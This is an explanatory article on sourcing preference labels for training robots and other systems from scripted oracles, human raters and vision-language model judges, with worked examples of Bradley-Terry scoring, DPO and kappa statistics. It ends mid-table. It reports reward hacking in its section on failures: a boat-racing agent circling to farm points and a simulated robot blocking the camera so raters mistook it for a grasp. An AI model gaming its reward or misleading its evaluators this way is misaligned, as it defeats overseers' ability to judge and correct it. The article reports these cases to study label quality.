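# Choosing between written oracles, human raters and vision-language model judges for preference labels

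## Preference labels, their three sources, and Cohen's kappa

A preference label records which of two things is better, such as two videos of a robot at work, two drives through the same junction or two generated images. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train machine-learning systems, mostly for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. The standard example is a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to flip from a reward function that took two hours to write by hand. It also learned from about 900 comparisons by a human evaluator, which took less than an hour and produced a much more elegant flip.

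A preference label can come from a written oracle (a hand-programmed scoring rule), a human rater, or a vision-language model (VLM). A VLM takes in images and text and answers in text, and it can be prompted to choose the better item. The three sources differ in cost and make different mistakes, so someone has to decide which source should label each pair, a decision called routing. Routing well takes some knowledge of how each source fails and a measure of how far two sources agree, usually Cohen's kappa.

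### One pair, three labels

Two short videos show a simulated robot arm trying to open a drawer. In video A, the arm pulls the drawer most of the way out, then the gripper slips off the handle. In video B, the gripper keeps a firm hold, but the drawer comes only halfway out. The two videos make a preference pair, and the label is "A", "B" or "tie".

A written oracle uses the simulator's coordinates, not the picture. Müller and Kudenko (2026) wrote one for this task in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Their rule compares the drawer's distance from its open position and, only if that is equal, the gripper's distance from the handle. Applied to the last frame of each video, the rule gives A. For whole clips, the common method is to add up the reward at every time step and prefer the clip with the larger sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) do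 this in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences.

A human rater watches both videos. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then showed them pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded any pair that the rater could not compare. Saying that the clips cannot be compared is an abstention, which, unlike a tie, gives no judgement about them.

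For the drawer, a rater might well choose B because she may think a robot that has lost its grip has failed, however far the drawer has moved. Müller and Kudenko discuss this ambiguity and conclude that it can lead to opposite labels, depending on whether control of the object or progress towards the goal ranks higher. The videos don't settle the ranking, so the instructions must specify it. An oracle's code already includes a ranking, whether or not its programmer thought about it.

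A VLM judge receives the images and a sentence that states the goal. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares single images using two prompts. It first prompts the model to describe how well each image achieves the goal, then feeds that description back and prompts for a 0 if the first image is better, a 1 if the second is, and a −1 if there is no discernible difference. It discards the pairs marked −1. *R2S-Eval* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, similarly has the VLM compare descriptions of two videos under the same criteria, but the VLM must choose one of them. On the drawer pair, a VLM would probably choose A, since an open drawer is the most visible thing in either video, or it might choose whichever letter its position bias favours.

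### From labels to a trained model

A label covers one pair, and a robot in training produces far more behaviour than anyone could compare. The standard solution is a reward model, a neural network that learns from the labelled pairs to give any single item a score *r*. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

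The left side is the probability that a source prefers A to B, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 higher, and 95% when A scores 3 higher. For a video, *r* is the sum of the rewards over its time steps.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from labels. The network's scores are arbitrary at first. For each pair, the network predicts the probability of the label that the source gave, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the network puts 73% on A, the penalty is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when it is B. In the second case, the training procedure adjusts the network so that B scores a little higher and A a little lower. After enough pairs, the network can score clips that nobody has labelled,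 and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that improves behaviour by trial and error) trains the robot to get high scores.

The formula assumes that each item has one fixed score, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects that human preferences drift during labelling, change with the framing of the question, and can be cyclic when the items are complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula also penalises slips heavily. If the model scores one clip 5 points above another and a tired rater picks the lower-scored clip by mistake, the penalty for that single label is about 5.0. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which reduces the penalty to about 2.9 and keeps a few careless answers from distorting the scores.

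Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It too rests on Bradley-Terry assumptions, as *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, points out. In place of a learned score it puts a quantity that the model in training already supplies:

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here π(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to output *x*, π_ref(*x*) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to that copy. Any term that is the same for both outputs cancels in the difference. Training on each labelled pair raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. This method requires no reward model and no trial and error. However, without a reward model to inspect for odd preferences before training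 begins, any bias in the labels goes directly into the finished model.

### How each source goes wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure of a written score. Engineers trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. The engineers used the score directly as a reward, without preference pairs. If the same score were used to label pairs of videos, it would always mark the circling boat as better than one that finished the race.

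Milder versions occur in ordinary benchmarks. In Müller and Kudenko's button-pressing experiments, a dense reward that human experts had designed using exact positions could lead to a sub-optimal policy. When the researchers learned a reward from a VLM's rather poor labels and used it only as a hint, the agent reached the best policy sooner.

Human raters fail when the picture misleads them. OpenAI's 2017 post on human preferences describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. They judged the clips properly by what they could see, but they couldn't see depth. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge distance. A written oracle with access to the coordinates would not have mislabeled these clips.

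A VLM judge's answer can depend on the order in which the two images are presented, a failure that neither of these examples shares. Müller and Kudenko took 100 images from the drawer-opening task and asked Ovis2, an open-weight VLM with 16 billion parameters, about every combination in both orders, 10,000 queries in all. Since every image appeared equally often in each position, a judge that based its answers on content would have picked the second image about half the time. Ovis2 picked the second image 9,335 times, picked the first 567 times, and expressed no preference 98 times. Its accuracy against the written oracle was 0.477, below the 0.495 it would have scored by always answering "second".

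The researchers chose Ovis2, a small model, because it runs cheaply on one graphics card. Its size may not explain its bias, however, because *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in the opposite direction, toward the edit shown first, in a commercial Gemini model. (The main text names the judge as Gemini-3-pro, and the supplement names it as Gemini-3.5-flash.) The judge compared a professional's edit of a long video with an edit by Gemini-3-pro. It preferred the professional edit in 55.6% of cases when that edit came first and in 20.2% when it came second.

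Developers can reduce this bias through training. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for VLM judges, includes a small Gemma judge trained with DPO. The two responses in each training pair share one sentence of evidence and differ only in the letter they choose. The pairs cover every rotation of the answer options, so the right answer appears equally often in each position and favoring the last option gives no advantage. The judge gained 10.6 points and its last-option bias fell, though it may not have disappeared.

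### Random errors and systematic ones

Random errors, such as a rater pressing the wrong key, are as likely to favour one kind of behaviour as another, so they cancel out as labels accumulate. If a source is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three labels on the same pair is right 84% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 97% of the time. People rarely collect eleven labels for one pair, but a reward model averages in roughly this way across thousands of similar pairs.

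Müller and Kudenko tested how random label errors affect training. In a door-opening task, they replaced the VLM with a written oracle and flipped its labels at random to reach a chosen accuracy, with 20 training runs per setting. Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning, and labels that were at least 60% accurate made learning more efficient. Their method uses the learned scores only as hints added to a true success signal, in a form that cannot change which policy is best. Errors do more harm when the reward model supplies the whole reward. Lee and colleagues trained robots that way with simulated teachers, one of which flipped 10% of its answers. They found that performance often suffered when the teachers could give wrong labels.

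A systematic error goes the same way each time. The boat score marks circling as better in every pair, so eleven copies of that label give no more information than one. People make systematic errors too. Besides the random flips, Lee and colleagues simulate a short-sighted teacher that gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn to give endings more weight too. Lambert warns that subtle biases of this kind pass from the data into the model, and that optimising too hard against the reward model then amplifies them.

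A judge's consistency is thus no evidence of its quality, because asking a VLM the same question in the same way mostly repeats its errors. Ogata and colleagues ran their judge three times with the videos in the same order. Any two runs agreed on 83–87% of the pairs, but the judge's majority verdict agreed with people on only 59.9%.

Swapping the order does help, but it removes one bias and leaves the others. When Ogata and colleagues averaged over both orders, the judge still preferred the Gemini edits, 62.1% to 37.9%, whereas people consistently preferred the professional ones. (The human study always showed the professional edit as Video A, so some of the people's preference may itself be an effect of position. Nobody measured it.)

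Position bias can act as either a random or a systematic error. Suppose a judge answers "second" regardless of content in 70% of pairs and labels the other 30% correctly. If the order is shuffled, the better video is second half the time, so 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65% of the labels are right, and the wrong ones favour no particular behaviour. The reward model still learns the right ranking, but with smaller gaps between the scores. Müller and Kudenko describe the same effect in their own training, where similar pairs with opposite labels pull the learned values towards zero. If a logging script instead always puts the newer robot's video second, the labels will show steady progress that never happened, and a larger dataset will only make the false result look more certain. Shuffling is easy and turns this systematic error into a nearly random one.

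### Cohen's kappa

To find out how two sources compare on a particular kind of material, a team can have both label the same sample of pairs. Such a sample is an audit set. Suppose that a human rater and a VLM label 100 pairs of drawer videos, with A standing for the video that came first, the order shuffled, and no ties allowed:

| | VLM says A | VLM says B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human says A** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
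| **Human says B** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two give the same label in 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so the raw agreement is 0.75. This flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. To get p_e, multiply the two sources' shares for each answer and add up the products. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, a paper on a variant of kappa, explains this step. The human answered A in 50% of pairs and the VLM in 65%. If both answered at random at these rates, they would both choose A in 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325 of the pairs and both choose B in 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175. That makes p_e = 0.50, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which means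 the two sources achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the sources agree less often than expected by chance.

Many papers describe kappa values in words. *The interrater reliability of static palpation of the thoracic spine*, a study of how far examiners agree when they press on a patient's back, uses a common scale on which 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and 0–0.20 is "slight". Ogata and colleagues report a kappa of 0.18 between their judge and people and call it "fair", one step above "slight", its rating on that scale. These words are conventions and do not establish whether labels are good enough to train on.

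For preference pairs there is a shortcut. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which each source's share of "A" answers exceeds one half. A little algebra gives p_e = ½ + 2*ab*. In the table the human's share is exactly one half, so *a* = 0, the second term disappears, and kappa reduces to 2p_o − 1 = 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50. With shuffled order and no ties, the better video comes first about half the time, and any source that goes by content will have a share near one half. One such source out of the two is enough. Even if the human had the VLM's habit and also said A in 65% of pairs, p_e would rise only to 0.545, and with the same raw agreement kappa would be 0.45. (Ties, or labels that mostly go one way, break the shortcut and make kappa itself harder to read. *Analysis of agreement between measures of subjective cognitive impairment and probable dementia* considers it sufficient alone only where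 the totals are fairly balanced.)

In the simplest design, then, kappa adds almost nothing to raw agreement. The table is more useful. The VLM chose the first video 65 times and the human 50 times, and their 25 disagreements split 20 to 5. If video position had no effect on the disagreements, the split should be nearly even, and one at least this uneven would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. *Visual assessment of movement quality*, a study of raters scoring a squat test, summarizes such an imbalance with a bias index, the difference between the two disagreement cells divided by the number of items. Here it is (5 − 20)/100 = −0.15. If the disagreements had split 12 to 13, kappa would be almost the same, but the table would suggest a different problem, perhaps unclear instructions.

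Kappa is also symmetric. Swapping the human and the VLM in the table leaves every product in p_e, and kappa itself, unchanged. A kappa of 0.50 is possible whether the human or the VLM is right in all 25 disputed pairs. Calling the human's labels "ground truth" assumes the human is right. Checking this requires evidence from outside the table, such as the drawer's measured position or a second look at the disputed pairs with the order reversed.

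A VLM's kappa with a human rater is easier to interpret alongside the kappa between two human raters on the same pairs. If the two raters reach only 0.55, a VLM at 0.50 agrees with a rater almost as well as another person would. If they reach 0.90, the VLM agrees much less well than a person would. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Two raters watching the robot hand through the same camera could have reached a kappa near 1 while both called the empty hand a grasp.

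## Simulated walkers: a simulator's reward against a crowd of raters

Researchers who develop methods for learning from preferences mostly test them on a written oracle's labels, which are free and immediate, and assume that people's labels would work about as well. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated walker, a two-legged figure that must learn to stand, walk or run.

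The walker comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with a hand-written reward for each task. The oracle prefers the clip with the larger total reward. Fifty people also judged each pair. They read a description of the task, watched both clips, and chose the first, the second, a tie or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped any pair for which that answer was "cannot tell".

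Labelling took place in ten rounds, one every 20,000 training steps. Each round had 200 pairs, and 100 of them went into the reward model. The extras were there to replace dropped pairs, which never numbered more than 27. The last round came at step 190,000, and the walker then trained to step 500,000 without new labels. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. Each pair got 50 opinions, more than most projects could pay for, so these labels are probably more consistent than most human labels.

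### The first round

Before the first round, the walker moved at random and then explored without any information about the task. All three tasks therefore started from the same 200 pairs, which both the crowd and the oracle labelled. From the second round on, each walker's behaviour depended on the labels it had already learned from, so the crowd and the oracle labelled different videos.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
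|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-round labels that match | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Return after the first round, crowd's labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Return after the first round, oracle's labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Return after the last round, crowd's labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Return after the last round, oracle's labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The returns are relative to that of a walker trained directly on the simulator's reward, so a return of 1 means that learning from labels worked just as well. Each return is an average over ten runs. The first-round returns come from 20,000 steps of training on that round's labels alone, and the crowd's labels led to higher returns on every task in that round.

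The ratio of 1.01 for running probably means that all the walkers were about equally bad. Metcalf and colleagues note that their training algorithm takes longer to learn walking and running than standing, even with the true reward, so after so few steps the reference walker can hardly have been running either. This weakens their argument from the running task that two sources can disagree a good deal and still produce similar results. Running had the lowest match and the smallest difference in returns, but almost any labels might have produced a small difference at that stage. The returns up to the last round support the argument better. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, the crowd and the oracle scored 0.59 and 0.60 on standing, 0.56 and 0.54 on walking, and 0.40 and 0.42 on running.

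The match figures also count ties as disagreement. In the first round the oracle never gave a tie, but the crowd gave some on every task, and each counts as a mismatch even though the crowd did not contradict the oracle. If a fifth of the crowd's running labels were ties (an invented figure), the two sources would agree on 0.58/0.80 = 73% of the pairs in which the crowd chose a side. Ties also change Cohen's kappa. Without them, the shortcut 2p_o − 1 gives 0.16 for running. With a fifth of the crowd's labels tied and the rest evenly split, chance agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and kappa rises to 0.30. An audit can avoid this problem by reporting ties separately.

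### More agreement, less useful labels

After the last round, the walker that learned from the crowd stayed at 0.61 on standing, while the one that learned from the oracle reached 0.96. The gap was smaller on walking and smallest on running, where the crowd's walker scored 0.53 and the oracle's 0.60. That difference is not far outside the variation between runs (0.03 for the crowd, 0.05 for the oracle).

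By that point both reward models were frozen, and each walker trained for 310,000 steps towards whatever its model scored highly, including behaviour that nobody had labelled. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd's reward model generalised less well to behaviour close to the goal. The raters agreed with one another more at the end than at the beginning, which suggests that they had not become confused, even though two competent walkers are hard to tell apart.

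The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa from two sources to any number of raters, who need not be the same people for every pair. For each pair of clips *i*, it starts from the chance that two raters drawn at random gave the same answer:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

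Here *n* is the number of raters, *n*_ij is the number who gave answer *j* to pair *i*, P̄ is the average of the P_i, and *p*_j is the share of all answers that were *j*. If 50 raters split 42 to 8, then P_i = (42 × 41 + 8 × 7)/(50 × 49) = 0.726. If every pair splits that way and the two answers are equally common overall, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.45. A split of 34 to 16 gives a kappa of about 0.11.

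Those examples are close to the first and last rounds of the experiment, although the real raters chose from four answers. In the first round, Fleiss' kappa was about 0.1, and the crowd's labels produced better walkers than the oracle's. In the last round, kappa was 0.45, and the crowd's labels produced worse walkers than the oracle's.

The low value at the start is less alarming than it looks, because Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between individual raters, whereas the reward model learned from the majority of 50. If each rater had a 68% chance of picking the better clip, the majority would pick it more than 99% of the time. In practice, agreement varied between pairs. About 30 pairs of flailing clips had a kappa near 0.5 by themselves, so raters must have been close to chance on most of the others.

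The high agreement at the end shows only that raters gave the same answers. By the eighth round, most standing pairs had high agreement, which was not true of walking or running. Yet over all ten rounds, the crowd matched the oracle least on standing, and its walker also fell furthest behind the oracle's on that task. This pattern could arise if raters misread the videos in the same way, or if they shared a sensible idea of good standing that differs from the simulator's. Metcalf and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right. They list as a main finding that labelling becomes harder for people as the walker improves, but when they discuss the rise in agreement, they suggest that choosing became easier.

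### Keeping only the labels that raters agree on

A natural rule for routing is to trust human raters where they agree and to send the other pairs to another judge or discard them. To test the first part of that rule, Metcalf and colleagues scored each first-round pair from 0, for evenly split votes, to 1, for a unanimous choice. Most pairs scored below 0.4, which corresponds to roughly 40 votes against 10. They then trained walkers on the 100 highest-scoring pairs, the 100 lowest-scoring pairs, or 100 random pairs.

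| Return after the first round | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 pairs with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on all three tasks. But the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than random ones on standing and much worse on walking, and their lead on running was within a standard deviation. Only 173 usable pairs remained, so the top and bottom sets of 100 shared 27 pairs, which probably made the difference between them look smaller than it is.

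Ties may explain the result. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's success in the first round to its weaker preferences, including its ties. A tie trains the reward model to give two clips similar scores, and a close vote often means the clips are similar in quality. A set with only clear winners loses that information, while a set of close calls has too few clear winners to establish which clips are better. A random sample has some of both. Nobody tested this explanation, for example by adding ties back to the high-agreement set.

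The result covers one round on one simulated body, but it directly shows a risk of routing pairs by rater agreement. A team that collects several votes per pair has reason to distrust the pairs with the lowest agreement, but no good reason to discard all the others below a high threshold. It should also keep ties instead of forcing a winner.

### Scoring with the oracle's own reward

Every return so far is measured in the simulator's reward, which the oracle also used to label the clips. This favours the oracle, because a walker that satisfied people completely would still lose points if their idea of good standing differed from what the reward measures. The crowd's early win therefore counts for more than its late loss, since its labels were not based on that reward.

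The walking task shows that this measure can reward behaviour that doesn't match the task's name. In the researchers' frames, the walker that learned "walk" from the crowd has both feet off the ground at once, so it is running. With the one that learned "run", it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground. The researchers say the two behaviours may technically be swapped. The walking score was still 0.80, so running evidently earns much of the simulator's reward for walking. A fairer final test would show new raters the finished walkers side by side, without saying which labels had trained them.

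In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained eight simulated robots on 700 human labels each, compared them with robots trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels, and scored them all with the simulator's reward. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as an oracle label and equally useful. On seven Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Each human result was a single run, while the oracle results were averages of three or five, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Contractors took three to five seconds to label a typical pair, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

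The results differ when policies are scored on a measure that comes from neither the raters nor the script. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from about 100 crowd workers with scripted labels on many tasks, including three simulated driving scenarios scored by success rate. Policies trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, against 63% for scripted labels and 70% for a hand-built reward with eight components. Most of the lead over scripted labels came from left turns (70% against 52%), while on cut-ins the scripted labels were ahead by one point. With three runs per setting, this is moderate evidence that a written score can train policies less well than human labels when a task involves several considerations at once.

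These workers had more help than Metcalf's crowd. They saw five examples with an expert's analysis, and the researchers discarded labels from workers who did badly on a set labelled by experts. In a trial on the left-turn task, examples and filtering together raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Part of the difference between the studies may come from the instructions rather than people's general ability to judge movement.

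Elsewhere the results were closer. The crowd's labels came out ahead on all five Atari games, but on three of them the margin was smaller than the spread between runs. On standard recordings of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, the training method could matter more than the source of the labels. With an algorithm called TD3BC and a simple reward network, scripted labels scored 74.8 and the crowd's labels 51.9. When the researchers replaced the simple network with a transformer, the crowd's labels scored 71.8 and scripted labels 63.3. A comparison of label sources that uses only one training method may therefore reflect the method as much as the labels.

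### Why people and summed reward disagree

Some disagreements between an oracle and a rater arise because the reward includes something the rater cannot see. The standard robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. They removed that penalty because it does not appear in a video. If they had kept it, the oracle and the rater would have disagreed over some clips however carefully the rater looked.

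Ties are another cause. Two sums of rewards are almost never exactly equal, so the oracle will choose a winner over a difference of 0.001, even though the two clips look the same to a person. This probably happens both early in training, when every clip shows flailing, and late, when every clip shows competent movement. In the last round of Metcalf's experiment, ties were about as common as clear preferences on walking and running.

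The most interesting cause is that people seem to judge where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of rewards within a clip its partial return and propose regret as a better account of human choices. Regret is the amount that the behaviour in a clip gives up compared with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results, it is

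$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the total reward that a perfect controller could still collect from a given moment. Partial return leaves out both V* terms.

Suppose a walker earns 1 point for each moment it is on its feet and none for each moment it is on the floor. The episode has ten moments left, and each clip lasts two.

- In clip A the walker is upright throughout but ends up toppling, and even a perfect controller would then lose three moments before it was standing again. At the start V* is 10. The clip earns 2 points, and 5 more are available from the eight moments that remain. Its regret is 10 − (2 + 5) = 3.
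- In clip B the walker starts on the floor and gets up as fast as anyone could. At the start V* is 8. The clip earns nothing, but it ends with the walker standing and 8 points still available. Its regret is 8 − (0 + 8) = 0.

The oracle prefers A by 2 points to 0, which gives A an 88% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. If regret replaces the sum, B has a 95% chance. Most people would probably choose B too, because they can see that walker A is about to fall and walker B has just recovered.

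Knox and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler task, a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, with 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They fitted the regret and partial-return models to part of the data and measured how well each predicted the rest. The average loss, calculated as in reward-model training, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). This means the regret model typically gave the observed answer a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, which supports the regret model more directly.

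These people had first learned the reward rules, expressed as dollar amounts, and driven the van themselves, whereas Metcalf's raters had only a description. Judging by regret also requires a rater to recognise good behaviour, which is easier with a van on a grid than with the balance of a two-legged robot. Applying the result to walkers is therefore an extrapolation, though older observations fit it. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the score rewards overtaking, which an untrained player almost never manages by chance. Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed one trained on the real score. Raters told to prefer an upright posture also taught Ant, a four-legged robot, better than the oracle did.

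Looking ahead in this way would help most early in training, when few clips earn much reward and it is useful to know which one came closer. It might also explain why the crowd's advantage on the walkers came in the first round. But raters can misjudge progress when a clip shows too little of it. In Qbert, another Atari game, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing. Yuan and colleagues later found the reverse for the same game, where agents trained on the crowd's labels scored about 11,300 and those trained on scripted labels scored about 8,200.

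### Simulated teachers and what they leave out

Since real crowds are slow and expensive, researchers often imitate human failings with an altered oracle. The best-known set of such teachers is in B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. It starts from a Bradley-Terry choice between two clips of *H* steps, with two dials:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t(A)$$

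The parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher total. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the teacher becomes the perfect oracle. The parameter γ reduces the weight of earlier steps. The model's other parameters are two thresholds and an error rate ε. Each teacher is the perfect oracle with one setting changed.

| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
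|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the probability above, so it errs mostly on close pairs | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistaken | Reverses its answer with probability ε, however clear the pair | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no label if the larger of the two reward sums is below δ_skip | δ_skip > 0 |
| Tying | Calls a tie if the two reward sums differ by less than δ_equal | δ_equal > 0 |

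With γ = 0.9, a step 20 steps before the end of the clip has only 12% of the weight of the last step. The skipping and tying teachers never give a wrong answer, and on the benchmark's hard four-legged walking task their labels were more useful than the perfect oracle's. That agrees with Metcalf's first round, where it seems to have helped that the crowd readily called ties.

All five teachers judge walking by the same reward as the perfect oracle, though they can apply it noisily or hesitantly. None accounts for what happens after the clip ends. In the example above, the toppling walker is upright to the end of the clip, so even the myopic teacher prefers A, as the oracle does.

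The simulated teachers also have no shared blind spot like the one that made raters see a grasp in an empty hand, and the benchmark does not simulate a crowd whose members disagree or whose agreement changes as the robot improves. The teacher that skips pairs could even remove those on which people helped most. Unless its threshold changes with the robot's skill, it will reject nearly all early clips as too poor to compare, whereas Metcalf's crowd labelled 173 of the 200 pairs in the first round and taught the robot better than the oracle did. Lee and colleagues say that there may be no single teacher that models real people exactly, and suggest combining several failings in one teacher, though it would still base its labels on the oracle's reward.

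More recent work suggests that the damage from even simple random mistakes depends on the behaviour in the recordings. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the human preference labels for recorded robot behaviour. (Their 0% condition still contains any mistakes the human raters made.) Preference Transformer, an established method, scored about 110 on recordings of a walker that included expert behaviour, and its score stayed there with 20% of labels reversed. On mixed-quality recordings of a one-legged hopper, it scored 74 with no reversals, 86 with 10% and 50 with 20%. The rise at 10% is probably noise, since results varied widely between runs, but reversing 20% of labels clearly lowered the hopper's score more than the walker's. A team therefore cannot predict the damage from the error rate alone.

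A team also cannot assume that a training method will respond to simulated labels as it does to human ones. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, ran three methods on both human and scripted labels for the same kind of robot tasks. Two of them performed about as well with either source. The third did much worse with the scripted labels, even though those followed the task's reward without error. The researchers concluded that nobody should treat the two sources as interchangeable. Their own method came first with both. But a team that had tried the third method only on scripted labels might have rejected it for a weakness that was much less visible with human ones.

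## Robot arms: vision-language model labels against a simulator's reward

Few projects can pay fifty people to judge every pair, as Metcalf and colleagues did for their walkers. A VLM can label pairs continuously for the cost of the computing. Its labels are easy to test on simulated robot arms because the simulator records exactly how far, for example, a drawer has moved, so a written oracle can label the same pairs. Agreement between the VLM and the oracle ranges from nearly perfect to slightly worse than guessing, depending on the VLM, the prompt and how different the two images are.

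### Learning a reward from a VLM's labels

Much of this work builds on *RL-VLM-F*, the 2024 method by Wang and colleagues. The system stores camera images of the robot as it acts, then draws random pairs for a VLM to label. A reward model trains on those labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. The improved reward model rescores all of the robot's stored experience, the robot trains on the new scores, and the cycle repeats. For a new task, the researchers change only the sentence that states the goal.

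The VLM labels each pair in the two stages described earlier, first writing a comparison and then giving a 0, a 1 or a −1. When the researchers skipped the written comparison, robots succeeded less often on three of four tasks. On all seven tasks, asking the VLM to score single images from 0 to 1 worked worse than asking it to compare pairs. In drawer-opening, the reward learned from these scores stayed at zero, probably because the VLM gave most images a zero and the reward model learned to do the same.

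Gemini-Pro labelled six of the tasks, and GPT-4V labelled the seventh, folding a cloth, on which Gemini-Pro did poorly. Three tasks came from Meta-World, a standard collection of tabletop tasks for a simulated arm. For these, the researchers made the robot transparent to focus the VLM on the object. This makes it easier to see how far a drawer has opened, but it also hides whether the gripper still holds the handle, the detail that made the drawer pair in the first section hard to judge.

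To check the labels, Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true progress. As the difference grew, the VLM gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer −1s. They show this trend in charts, without giving exact numbers, and it was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

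Robots trained on the VLM's labels did at least as well as robots trained on the simulator's labels on every task except cloth folding. They did better on Sweep Into, where the arm pushes a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect this is because the simulator's reward gives a bonus for grasping the cube, which pushing doesn't require. *PRIMT*, by a separate team (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also beat the simulator's labels on this task with a different VLM method. So a label that differs from the simulator's isn't always bad, and accuracy measured against a simulator's reward may understate how useful a judge is.

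### Two small judges on seven tasks

Müller and Kudenko's drawer test of Ovis2 was one of seven tests, each with 10,000 comparisons of 100 images. Ovis2 judged four Meta-World tasks, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, judged three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The images showed an expert controller performing the task, from the first approach to completion.

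| Task | Judge | Chose first | Chose second | No preference | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 59.4% | 0.19 |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 54.7% | 0.09 |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 11% | 89% | 0.3% | 48.5% | −0.03 |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 6% | 93% | 1% | 47.7% | −0.05 |
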